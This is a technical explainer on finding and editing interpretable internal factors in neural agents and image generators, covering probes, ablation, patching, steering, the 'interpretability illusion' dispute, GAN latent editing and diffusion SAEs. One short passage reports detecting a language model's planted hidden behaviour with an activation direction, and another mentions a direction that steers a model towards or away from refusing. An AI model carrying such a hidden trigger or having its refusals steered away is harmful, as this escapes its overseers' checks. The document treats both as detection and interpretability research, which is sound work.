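# Finding Interpretable, Controllable Internal Factors in Learned AI Agents

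## What an internal factor is, and how to test whether it drives behaviour

A learned agent is a program that acts in an environment and gets its behaviour from training instead of hand-written rules. A neural network, called the policy, turns the agent's observations into actions. Such agents walk in physics simulators, find their way through mazes, play chess, move robot arms and, where the network is a language model, carry out tasks on a computer. Their designers choose the training procedure, but they do not choose how the trained network arrives at its actions, and mostly do not know. Interpretability research on agents looks for internal factors in the network's activations. An internal factor is a quantity with a meaning a person can state, such as a goal's location, a walking speed or a move planned for later, that someone can find in the activations and change while the network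 runs.

Activations hold far more information than behaviour depends on. A camera image of a corridor shows the colour of the walls, for example, and some trace of that colour usually remains several layers into the network, whether or not it affects where the agent turns. Finding a factor and showing that it drives behaviour therefore require separate tests.

### Where a factor can sit

At each time step $t$, an agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, a list of joint angles or a chess position. The policy $\pi$ computes an action $a_t = \pi(o_t)$, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives $o_{t+1}$. A rollout is one run from the start of an episode to its end. In reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a numerical reward $r_t$, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over a rollout. Other policies learn by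 imitating recorded demonstrations, without a reward.

The network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns the observation $o_t$ into the action $a_t$. We write $h \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the $d$ activations of one layer on one observation. The simplest candidate for a factor is a single unit, which is one entry $h_i$ of $h$. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images and game boards, arrange their units in channels, which are grids laid out like the input. A channel for the goal, for example, could have its highest value at the cell where the goal is.

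A factor may also spread over many units. It then corresponds to a direction, a vector $v$ of length 1, and its strength on a given observation is the projection $v^\top h$. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains how this depends on the part of the network. Some layers pass each unit separately through a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. This singles out individual units, so a factor may line up with one of them. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, carry information between layers in a running sum called the residual stream. No operation there singles out individual units, so a factor can lie along any direction.

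According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more factors in a layer than the layer has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each unit then helps represent several unrelated factors, so its activity has no single meaning. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis unproven for large language models, partly because units with several meanings can also arise in networks with enough dimensions to represent each factor separately.

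Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\, z$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $z$ has several times as many entries as $h$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in activation space, and $z_i$ is the amount of that direction in the current activation. Standard training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, a penalty weighted by $\lambda$, pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The columns usually have to keep length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to match,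 without making $z$ any sparser. The penalty also shrinks the values of features that are clearly present. Some variants avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

To name an SAE feature, a researcher (or now often a language model) looks at the inputs on which $z_i$ is high and guesses what they share. The SAE's training objective doesn't refer to the agent's actions, so a named feature is only a candidate for a factor that drives behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role. Their definition of a feature requires both that its activation predict the presence of a concept and that it causally affect behaviour involving that concept.

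### Reading a factor with a probe

A probe tests the predictive half. A researcher runs the policy, records the activations $h$ together with the true value $y$ of the factor, and fits a small model, usually a linear one:

$$\hat y = w^\top h + b$$

For a yes-or-no factor, a function converts the sum into a probability. If the probe predicts $y$ well on data it was not trained on, the layer contains information about $y$ that a weighted sum can extract, and $w$ is a first guess at the factor's direction.

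A good score leaves three things open. The probe may have picked up a property that merely correlates with $y$. Later layers may never use the information. And a flexible enough probe may do the work itself, fitting accidents of the data when the layer contains nothing of the kind. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this last worry. They gave the same inputs random labels, so that only memorisation by the probe could produce a good score, and defined

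$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which is one reason to prefer them. For numerical factors, such as speed or a coordinate, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a corresponding measure. It divides the probe's error by its average error on randomly permuted targets, then subtracts the result from 1. If a probe misses the goal's position by 2 cells on average, and by 8 with permuted targets, the measure is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

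Random labels can be a misleading baseline for a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned a random tag to each distinct word, and its probe scored 74.48% on these tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The activations encode which word is present, so a probe can learn each word's tag, which breaks the baseline's assumption that activations cannot encode the random labels.

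A control is more useful when it tests for the shortcut a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict, from a language model's internal state partway through written reasoning, whether a patch with that state will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the state's position in the text. To test for this, one control gives all states at the same position a shared random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the shuffled-label control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1). The same problem can arise with agents. Distance to the goal tends to shrink during a rollout,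 so a probe for distance may instead be detecting how much time has passed.

Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. This is enough for detecting a behaviour, which requires only a reliable correlation. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model with a planted hidden behaviour, where projecting activations onto one simple direction separated inputs that triggered the behaviour from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. Explaining why an agent acted, or making it act differently, requires editing the activations.

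### Ablation, patching and steering

Along a direction $v$ of length 1, all three edits have the same form,

$$h' = h + \beta v,$$

and differ in the number $\beta$. The network then carries on from $h'$ as usual and produces an action.

Ablation removes the factor, with $\beta = -v^\top h$, so that the projection on $v$ becomes zero. For a unit or a channel the researcher simply sets the values to zero, or to their average over many runs. If $M$ is some measure of the behaviour, such as the share of rollouts that reach the goal, a natural score is

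$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{ablated}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}.$$

A fall from 90% to 30% is a relative drop of 0.67. Removing a direction found by a probe is called amnesic probing. Researchers often repeat the removal, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear trace of the factor remains.

A drop in performance shows that the behaviour depends on something along $v$, but not necessarily on the named factor, because removal is rarely precise and may remove other factors too. The edit may also disrupt the network by giving later layers an unfamiliar input, as when a researcher sets a unit that normally stays around 5 to 0. Setting the unit to its average value instead reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. If performance does not drop, the behaviour may still depend on the factor. The network may hold a second copy of the information, or later components may take over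 when the usual ones are disabled, which Barez and colleagues list as the "hydra effect".

Patching replaces the factor's value with one from another run. Take a source run $A$ and a receiving run $B$, and set $\beta = v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B$. Only the component along $v$ changes; everything perpendicular to it stays as it was in $B$. The usual score is the share of the behavioural difference that the patch carries over:

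$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M(B\ \text{patched from}\ A) - M(B)}{M(A) - M(B)}$$

A value near 1 means that $B$ now behaves like $A$. The ratio becomes erratic when the two runs already behaved almost alike, and it can go above 1 or below 0.

Patching is a stronger test than ablation because it tests a more specific prediction. When we ablate a factor, we predict that some behaviour will get worse, which almost any damage can cause. When we patch from a run with the goal on the left into a run with the goal on the right, we predict that the agent will turn left, and damage seldom causes a left turn at the correct place. If the two runs also differ in lighting or in the agent's speed, the patch may have transferred that difference instead, so the runs should differ only in the factor being tested. Patching one direction rather than a whole unit or layer raises a further problem, which the next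 example illustrates.

Steering does not use a source run. The researcher picks $\beta = \alpha$ freely, or overwrites the projection with a chosen value, and usually keeps the edit in place at every time step. A positive result shows that a person can turn the direction up or down to get more or less of the behaviour, including in situations for which no suitable source run exists. For someone who wants to operate the agent, this is the strongest result. It can be weaker evidence than a patch about how the agent normally works, since $\alpha v$ may push activations to values that no observation ever produces. Successful steering also does not show that the direction is the only structure involved. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction that moves a language model towards or away from refusing requests, while other structures in the same network may also represent refusal.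 Conversely, someone can locate a mechanism correctly and still find that editing it gives poor control.

### An example with three hidden units

Suppose a small wheeled agent drives down a corridor, and its policy has three hidden units. The turn it makes is

$$a = h_1 + h_3,$$

with positive values to the right. Unit $h_1$ carries the bearing of the goal. Unit $h_2$ carries the wall colour, $1$ for blue and $-1$ for red, and has no connection to the action. Unit $h_3$ is zero in every ordinary run. In a blue corridor with the goal a little to the right, the activations are $(0.5,\, 1,\, 0)$ and the turn is $0.5$.

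A probe recovers the wall colour from $h_2$ without error. Setting $h_2$ to any other value leaves the turn at $0.5$. So far, the tests correctly show that the colour is present and that the agent does not use it.

Now we patch along the direction $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt 2$. The source is a run in a red corridor with the goal in the same place, where the activations are $(0.5,\, -1,\, 0)$. The projection onto $v$ is $(h_2 + h_3)/\sqrt 2$, which equals $-1/\sqrt 2$ in the source and $1/\sqrt 2$ in the receiving run, so $\beta = -\sqrt 2$ and the edit adds $(0, -1, -1)$. The patched activations are $(0.5,\, 0,\, -1)$, the turn is $-0.5$, and the agent turns left.

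| Edit to the run in the blue corridor | $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| none | $(0.5,\ 1,\ 0)$ | $0.5$ |
| repaint the walls red | $(0.5,\ -1,\ 0)$ | $0.5$ |
| patch $h_2$ alone from the red corridor | $(0.5,\ -1,\ 0)$ | $0.5$ |
| patch $h_3$ alone | $(0.5,\ 1,\ 0)$ | $0.5$ |
| patch all three units | $(0.5,\ -1,\ 0)$ | $0.5$ |
| patch along $(h_2+h_3)/\sqrt 2$ | $(0.5,\ 0,\ -1)$ | $-0.5$ |
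| ablate $(h_2+h_3)/\sqrt 2$ | $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5)$ | $0$ |

Repainting the walls never changes where the agent turns, but someone who ran only the patch along $v$ would conclude that wall colour decides the turn, and the ablation in the last row would seem to confirm it. The patch misleads because $v$ combines $h_2$, which varies with colour but has no influence on the action, with $h_3$, which influences the action but never varies. The difference between the runs comes from $h_2$, and the patch writes half of it into $h_3$.

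This direction is easy to find by accident. In ordinary runs $h_3$ is always zero, so a probe with equal weights on $h_2$ and $h_3$ predicts the colour exactly as well as one that uses $h_2$ alone. A fitting method that favours small weights would pick the second probe, but otherwise either could result. An automatic search for the direction whose patch changes the action most would do worse, because it would favour the mixture.

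### The dispute over misleading directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. They call a direction such as $h_2$ disconnected, because no value along it changes the output, and one such as $h_3$ dormant, because ordinary inputs do not move it but other values would change the output. They prove that an equal mixture of the two gives the largest effect. They propose testing for the illusion by splitting $v$ into a nullspace part, which the following weights cancel, and a rowspace part, the remainder, then patching along the rowspace part only. In the corridor example, the rowspace part points along $(1, 0, 1)$. The two runs have the same values of $h_1$ and $h_3$, so this patch does nothing and the supposed influence of colour disappears.

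Makelov and colleagues' main evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands something over, the model has to continue with "Mary". They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names, both in the residual stream and in a block of units in layer 8 that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to this task. They scored each patch by how much of the model's preference for the correct name it removed. A score above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

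| Patch | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| layer 8 block, all units | −8% | 0.0% |
| layer 8 block, found direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, rowspace part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| residual stream, found direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, rowspace part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

One direction inside the block had a large effect although the whole block had none, just as in the corridor. Removing the direction's nullspace part eliminated most of that effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same test. Such blocks make this possible because the weights that follow map 3,072 units to 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions that affect nothing downstream. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions even after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which is evidence against the idea that the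 block had learned something about name order.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method under criticism, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs make activations vary along some directions while later weights are sensitive to others, and that there is no reason for the two sets to line up neatly. A faithful direction will therefore normally have a nullspace part too, so having one does not count against it. They add that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and that the preference score can make a patch look more effective than it is. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score by arguing that several components usually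 contribute to the same task, so three contributions of this size together would flip the answer.

The reply's most pointed argument uses a three-unit network from the original paper, with hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal, so the correct direction is $(0,0,1)$. The rowspace part of that direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the rowspace part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Under the proposed test, the correct direction would therefore count as an illusion.

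This result depends on leaving the rowspace part at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. The rescaling improves the result, though they expect it to make matters worse. Patching along the rescaled vector turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(1,\, 1.6,\, 1.8)$, and the output is $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$, so the correct direction passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one rowspace direction and both vectors reduce to it. The toy network therefore cannot settle whether the test works, and the evidence has to come from GPT-2.

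The two groups hardly disagree about the facts here. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 70% of answers to flip in the residual stream and 4% in the layer 8 block. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a part of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their toy network, rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Their claim that the direction is an illusion depends on treating components such as blocks and attention heads as the proper parts of an explanation. They also concede that the block could contain two real signals that cancel, though they think this is unlikely to happen in every such block.

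On either reading, the patch in the corridor shows that an input to $h_3$ would change the agent's turn, but not that the agent turns because of wall colour.

### What makes a result credible

The easiest safeguard is a control intervention, which applies the same edit, at the same size, to a random or irrelevant unit or direction. Barez and colleagues recommend it for ablation in particular, using random sets of components that match the chosen set in size. If removing 20 random channels hurts performance as much as removing the 20 supposed goal channels, the experiment has only measured how fragile the network is to losing channels. In a wide layer, a random direction is a weak control because it overlaps very little with any given direction that later layers depend on. A direction for some other real factor is a stricter control.

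An edit should also be specific, so editing a speed factor should change speed and leave balance and heading alone. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on it and on a set of control behaviours. If an edit shifts speed by 0.8 and balance by 0.2, in comparable units, the score is 0.8. The score depends heavily on which control behaviours researchers measure. If they record only speed, an edit that slows a walker by making it stumble will look specific.

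Damage is a less likely explanation if the edit shows a dose response, meaning that the behaviour changes gradually as $\alpha$ grows and changes in the other direction when the sign of $\alpha$ is reversed. Nearly every edit ruins the behaviour when $\alpha$ is large enough, so a single large $\alpha$ is the least informative setting to report. It also helps to check whether the edited activations stay within the range that ordinary rollouts produce.

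The direction in the corridor example would pass all of these checks except the one on ranges. A random direction of the same length would usually have a smaller effect, no other behaviour would get worse, and steering along the corridor direction changes the turn by exactly $\alpha/\sqrt 2$. Comparisons with the table's other rows reveal the problem with this direction. They involve changing the factor in the environment itself, patching the whole layer, and checking whether one direction has a larger effect than everything that contains it. Makelov and colleagues also advise searching where all the information has to pass, such as the residual stream.

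Testing a factor in new situations checks whether it exists beyond the data used to find it. Wu and colleagues make this criticism of another of the original experiments, which fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Many directions will change one particular answer into another, but most of them will have no effect on the answer about a third fact. For an agent, this means finding the factor on one set of mazes, terrains or instructions and testing it on others. Repeating the search with a different random seed also helps, especially for SAEs, which can learn different features each time.

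These checks can all be run on a single action, but that is not enough for an agent. Most methods for tracing a language model's computation explain the choice of one token (a word or piece of a word), and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an open difficulty. The difficulty is greater for agents because each action changes the next observation. An edit that turns the wheels slightly left may fade within a second as the policy corrects for it, or it may carry the agent into a part of the environment where the factor means something else. A test therefore needs to compare whole rollouts with and without the edit, from the same starting states, on measures such as distance covered, goals reached, falls and total reward.

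## Image generators, and how agents differ from them

Several methods for finding factors in agents come from work on image generators, most of it from 2018 to 2021. Generators are easier to study than agents because their output is a picture. If an edit is supposed to make a face older, anyone can check by looking at the new face.

Most image generators of those years were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers, the latent vector $z$, and computes an image $G(z)$. The latent vector typically has 512 entries, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. During training, a second network learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and the generator's weights change to make that harder.

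### From a latent vector to a picture

In Progressive GAN, a much-studied generator of the period, the first layer computes

$$y = Az + b,$$

and the layers after it turn $y$ into a coarse grid of features and then into a full-size image. StyleGAN first passes $z$ through a small network $M$ to get a new vector $w = M(z)$, and feeds $w$ into every layer. BigGAN, which produces images of a requested class such as huskies, feeds $z$ itself into every layer.

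To edit a picture, a researcher picks a unit vector $n$ and generates $G(z + \alpha n)$. This changes the first layer's output from $y$ to $y + \alpha An$, which is the same shift for every picture. The edit can change age, pose or lighting because $z$ is the only input that varies between Progressive GAN pictures. If the generator can produce both young and old faces, some change in $z$ must turn one into the other, and the face ages gradually along the way because nearby values of $z$ give similar pictures. Experiments found that a single straight direction ages every face, but this is only approximately true and doesn't follow from the reasoning above.

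### Switching channels on and off

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) edited the generator's channels instead of $z$, using Progressive GANs trained on photographs of rooms and churches. Their method first matches channels to objects. It enlarges a channel's grid to the size of the image, marks the area where the channel exceeds a threshold, and compares this area with the pixels that a separate segmentation network labels as, say, "table". The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100-pixel regions that share 50 pixels score 50/150 = 0.33. One channel in the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint.

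A match is only a correlation, so the method then intervenes. It sets channels to zero, or to a high constant, and measures how much of object $c$ appears at the edited locations:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

Most objects depend on several channels. To find the set for an object, Bau and colleagues gave every channel a weight between 0 and 1, applied the intervention in proportion to the weights, and adjusted them to make $\delta$ large while keeping the weights small.

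Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains or windows from a generator's pictures of conference rooms by turning off 20 of its 512 channels, choosing a different 20 for each type of object. Tables and chairs shrank but seldom disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs are part of what defines a conference room for this generator, though the result would be the same if other channels could also produce chairs. Inserting objects worked only in suitable surroundings. Turning on the same 20 door channels added a door of fitting size and style to a building, but had no effect in the sky or on a tree. Some later layer suppresses the signal there, but the paper doesn't explain how.

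The best-controlled result comes from removing visual glitches. Bau and colleagues hand-picked 20 channels that were active where pictures looked wrong and switched them off. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random channels left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for the random edit. The researchers measured the distance on pictures in which the glitch channels were especially active, so switching off random channels may have removed less activity. Switching off other channels that were equally active in those pictures would have been a stricter comparison.

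### A classifier's boundary in latent space

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, edited $z$ itself and used labelled pictures to find the direction. They assume that the score of an attribute, such as how old a face looks, is

$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^\top z,$$

so that a step of $\alpha$ along $n$ adds $\lambda\alpha$ to the score from any starting point. To find $n$, they generated 500,000 faces, and a separately trained network scored each one for age, gender, smile, eyeglasses and pose. For each attribute they kept the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their latent vectors. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is $n$. In other words, they fitted a linear probe and then steered along it.

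On Progressive GAN, the classifiers were over 95% accurate on extreme faces they had not trained on, and over 75% accurate on the 480,000 faces outside the two groups. The second figure is the better test of the assumption because the first leaves out middle-aged faces.

A probe on $z$ has an advantage over most probes. Researchers draw $z$ at random, so no hidden third factor can influence both $z$ and the age of the face. For a standard normal $z$ and a smooth score, a result known as Stein's lemma makes the point exact:

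$$\mathbb{E}[\,z\, f(G(z))\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,\nabla_z f(G(z))\,]$$

The left side measures how the score correlates with each entry of $z$, and the right side is the average effect of slightly changing that entry. Here correlation matches causal effect, at least on average over all faces, though in general it need not.

The edits still change attributes other than the intended one, and researchers call factors linked in this way entangled. Under the linear assumption, the scores of two attributes have a correlation of exactly $n_1^\top n_2$, the dot product of their directions, across random pictures. In Progressive GAN's training photographs, age, gender and eyeglasses are correlated, with older men more likely to wear glasses. A generator that reproduces those correlations must have overlapping directions, so an edit that makes a face older will also make it more masculine.

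Shen and colleagues subtract the overlap and move along $n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$ instead. If $n_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for age and $n_2 = (1, 0)$ for gender, with $\lambda = 1$ for both, a step of 1 along $n_1$ raises the age score by 1 and the gender score by 0.6. Adding the corrected direction, $(0, 0.8)$, raises the age score by 0.64 and leaves the gender score unchanged. In Progressive GAN, this correction let them add glasses to a face with much less change in age and gender. In StyleGAN's space of $w$ vectors, the directions are already nearly perpendicular, so the correction has almost no effect, yet age and eyeglasses remain entangled. The entries of $w$ do not follow a standard normal distribution, so the formula linking correlation to overlap does not apply.

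Large steps fail too. For a random $z$, the projection $n^\top z$ is standard normal, so fewer than one in a million latent vectors lie more than 5 units from the boundary. When Shen and colleagues moved a face's latent vector far beyond that range, the face became a different person's.

### Directions without labels

InterFaceGAN finds only attributes for which someone already has a predictor. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, avoided labels by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. PCA on $z$ would be useless, since $z$ varies equally in every direction. For StyleGAN they instead drew a million values of $z$, computed $w = M(z)$ for each, and ran PCA on the results. Each component $v_k$ then becomes a slider,

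$$w' = w + x_k v_k,$$

and a person moves the slider and names what changes. For BigGAN they ran PCA on the outputs of the first layer and used linear regression to find the matching directions in $z$.

On faces, the first component mostly changed apparent gender, while the second rotated the head and also changed apparent gender. When Härkönen and colleagues fed the shifted $w$ to only the first three layers, the second component changed little besides the head's rotation. Restricting an edit to some layers became one of the method's main tools.

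Their control used pictures of cats. When they fixed the first eight components and randomised the other 504, the pose stayed the same and the cat's appearance changed. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the pose changed and the appearance stayed the same. Eight random directions did not separate pose from appearance in this way. Size explains part of this contrast, because eight random directions out of 512 carry on average 1.6% of the variation and would change little whatever they controlled. Stronger evidence is that when they enlarged single random directions until the effects were visible, each one mixed pose with appearance. All of this evidence is visual, without measurements.

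GANSpace also found entanglements that seem to come from the training photographs. Making a car sportier also puts it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opens its mouth. Other edits work only on some pictures. The wrinkle slider ages adults but has no significant effect on a child's face, and the lipstick slider does little to men's faces.

SeFa, short for semantic factorisation, needs neither labels nor samples. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, looked for the direction that moves the first layer's output furthest:

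$$\max_n \lVert An \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } n^\top n = 1$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $A^\top A\,n = \lambda n$, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, and the largest eigenvalues mark the most influential directions. For example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with eigenvalues 9 and 1. A step of length 1 along the first moves $y$ by 3, and along the second by 1. The calculation takes less than a second for a real generator. For StyleGAN, $A$ is the matrix that converts $w$ into each layer's settings.

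SeFa and GANSpace find the same directions if $z$ is standard normal and the first layer is linear. GANSpace finds them by sampling and SeFa by algebra. In this case $y$ has covariance $AA^\top$, and regressing its principal components back onto $z$ gives the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, apart from their lengths. *OptGAN* (2022) also treats SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights. The two methods can differ in StyleGAN, where $w$ varies more in some directions than in others. In Shen and Zhou's study on StyleGAN, 59% of users preferred SeFa's edits and 41% preferred GANSpace's.

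Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on Progressive GAN. They moved 2,000 faces along each direction and recorded the average change in scores from an attribute predictor.

| Direction | Gender score | Age score | Eyeglasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN, gender | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, age | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, eyeglasses | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
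| SeFa, gender | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| SeFa, age | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| SeFa, eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction changes gender more than it changes eyeglasses, even though its classifier was trained on eyeglasses labels. SeFa has no eyeglasses direction, and the row labeled eyeglasses is identical to the gender row. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses alter too little of the picture to count as a large variation. SeFa and GANSpace both rank directions by how much change they produce, even though a user may want a factor that changes little.

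### Diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Most image generators are now diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove some of it at each step, often for dozens of steps. The same network runs at each step on the previous step's output. No single vector has the role that $z$ has in a GAN. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) describes several candidates, including the encoded text and the h-space. The h-space is the set of activations at the narrowest layer of a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it. Skip connections carry information around that layer, so the h-space does not contain everything that shapes the picture. Early methods still edited it much as GAN researchers edited $z$. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that one such method, Asyrp, replaces $h_t$ with $h_t + \Delta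 h_t$ during part of the process.

SAEs have since become a common way to find the directions, and they show that an edit's effect depends on when it is made. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of Stable Diffusion v1.4's 50 steps. From features at the first step, they could predict roughly where objects would end up, with an IoU of about 0.26. In the early steps, strengthening an object's features in one quarter of the image and suppressing them elsewhere moved the object there. By the middle steps, the same kind of edit distorted the image without moving the object. An early edit towards a cartoon look rearranged the scene without making it a cartoon, a middle one changed the style and kept the layout, and a late one affected only fine texture. The early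 edits had to be strong, and Tinaz and colleagues suspect this is because information bypassed the edits through the skip connections.

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose a feature for a particular edit. It describes each SAE feature by the 64 image patches that activate it most, and uses SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a shared space, to find the feature closest to a request such as "red dress". Subtracting the representation of "dress" first keeps the search from returning a feature for dresses of any colour. The method then adds the feature's direction inside the dress area at every step. Over 1,000 test cases, the best single features achieved 78% to 86% of the gain from a reference direction computed from a finished picture of the desired result.

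Those percentages are probably too high. Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the outcome, and for each case they kept whichever strength scored highest. Choosing the best of several noisy results would raise the average score even for a useless direction. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which tests non-linear edits on the FLUX.1 generators, uses a stricter procedure, fixing one strength per attribute on calibration images before testing on others. Xu and colleagues also found that better-matched features did not consistently leave the rest of the picture unchanged. They attribute this to choosing a feature by what activates it, while its side effects depend on what its direction adds to the network.

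Other recent methods continue the older approaches. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) derives directions from the model's weights, as SeFa did, and *CASL* (2026) returns to using labels to link SAE features to named attributes.

### What changes when the network is an agent

A researcher can draw as many latent vectors as they need from an image generator's known distribution and get a fair sample of its outputs. An agent's activations can't be sampled this way because they depend on its observations, which depend on its earlier actions. If a walking policy has only run on flat ground, PCA on its activations will only show how they vary on flat ground. An edit that changes the policy's behaviour also changes which activations occur afterwards, so directions found before the edit may no longer describe the agent.

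Studies of agents also lack the protection against confounding that random sampling gave InterFaceGAN. A generator's activations produce the picture that the labels describe, whereas an agent's labels usually describe its surroundings, which its activations respond to. If the goal tends to be on the right in blue corridors, a direction for wall colour will predict right turns without causing them.

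Unlike a picture, an action usually can't be judged on its own. The same torque at a robot's knee pushes the body forward when the foot is on the ground and swings the leg when it is in the air. Turning left is the right move at one junction in a maze and a mistake at the next. Context also matters in image generators, as with the doors that would not appear in the sky, but a researcher can see that failure in the picture. To find out what an agent's action did, a researcher often has to continue the episode.

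The largest difference is that an agent acts in a closed loop, where each action changes the next observation. A GAN generates its image in a single pass. A diffusion model feeds its output back into itself, so an early edit can rearrange a whole scene, but it runs for a set number of steps and nothing outside the model affects them.

### An edit that fades and an edit that grows

Let $x(t)$ be a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane at step $t$. The policy steers back by a fraction $k$ of that distance, and an edit to its activations adds a constant push $b$:

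$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t) + b$$

The vehicle stops drifting when the correction $k\,x$ equals the push $b$, which happens at $x = b/k$. Starting from $x(0) = 0$, the position for $k \neq 0$ is

$$x(t) = \frac{b}{k}\left(1 - (1-k)^t\right),$$

and for $k = 0$ it is simply $bt$. With $b = 0.2$:

| Correction $k$ | $x$ after 1 step | after 5 steps | after 20 steps | in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
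| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | settles at 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | settles at 2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | grows by 0.2 per step |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 11.5 | grows faster and faster |

The edit has the same effect on the first action in every row, but after 20 steps the results differ by a factor of more than 25, entirely because of how the policy and the environment respond. A negative $k$ represents a situation that makes errors worse, such as a walker that has begun to tip over.

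This makes both positive and negative results harder to interpret. When $k = 0.5$, the vehicle ends up 0.4 from the middle, where the correction exactly cancels the push. Comparing its steering with an unedited vehicle's late in the run would show no difference, even though the edit is still active. When $k = 0$, a small bias with no particular meaning can move the vehicle 4 units off course and look like a powerful factor. Comparing actions on identical observations, with and without the edit, gives $b$. Running whole episodes gives the distance travelled, and calculating either number from the other requires knowing $k$.

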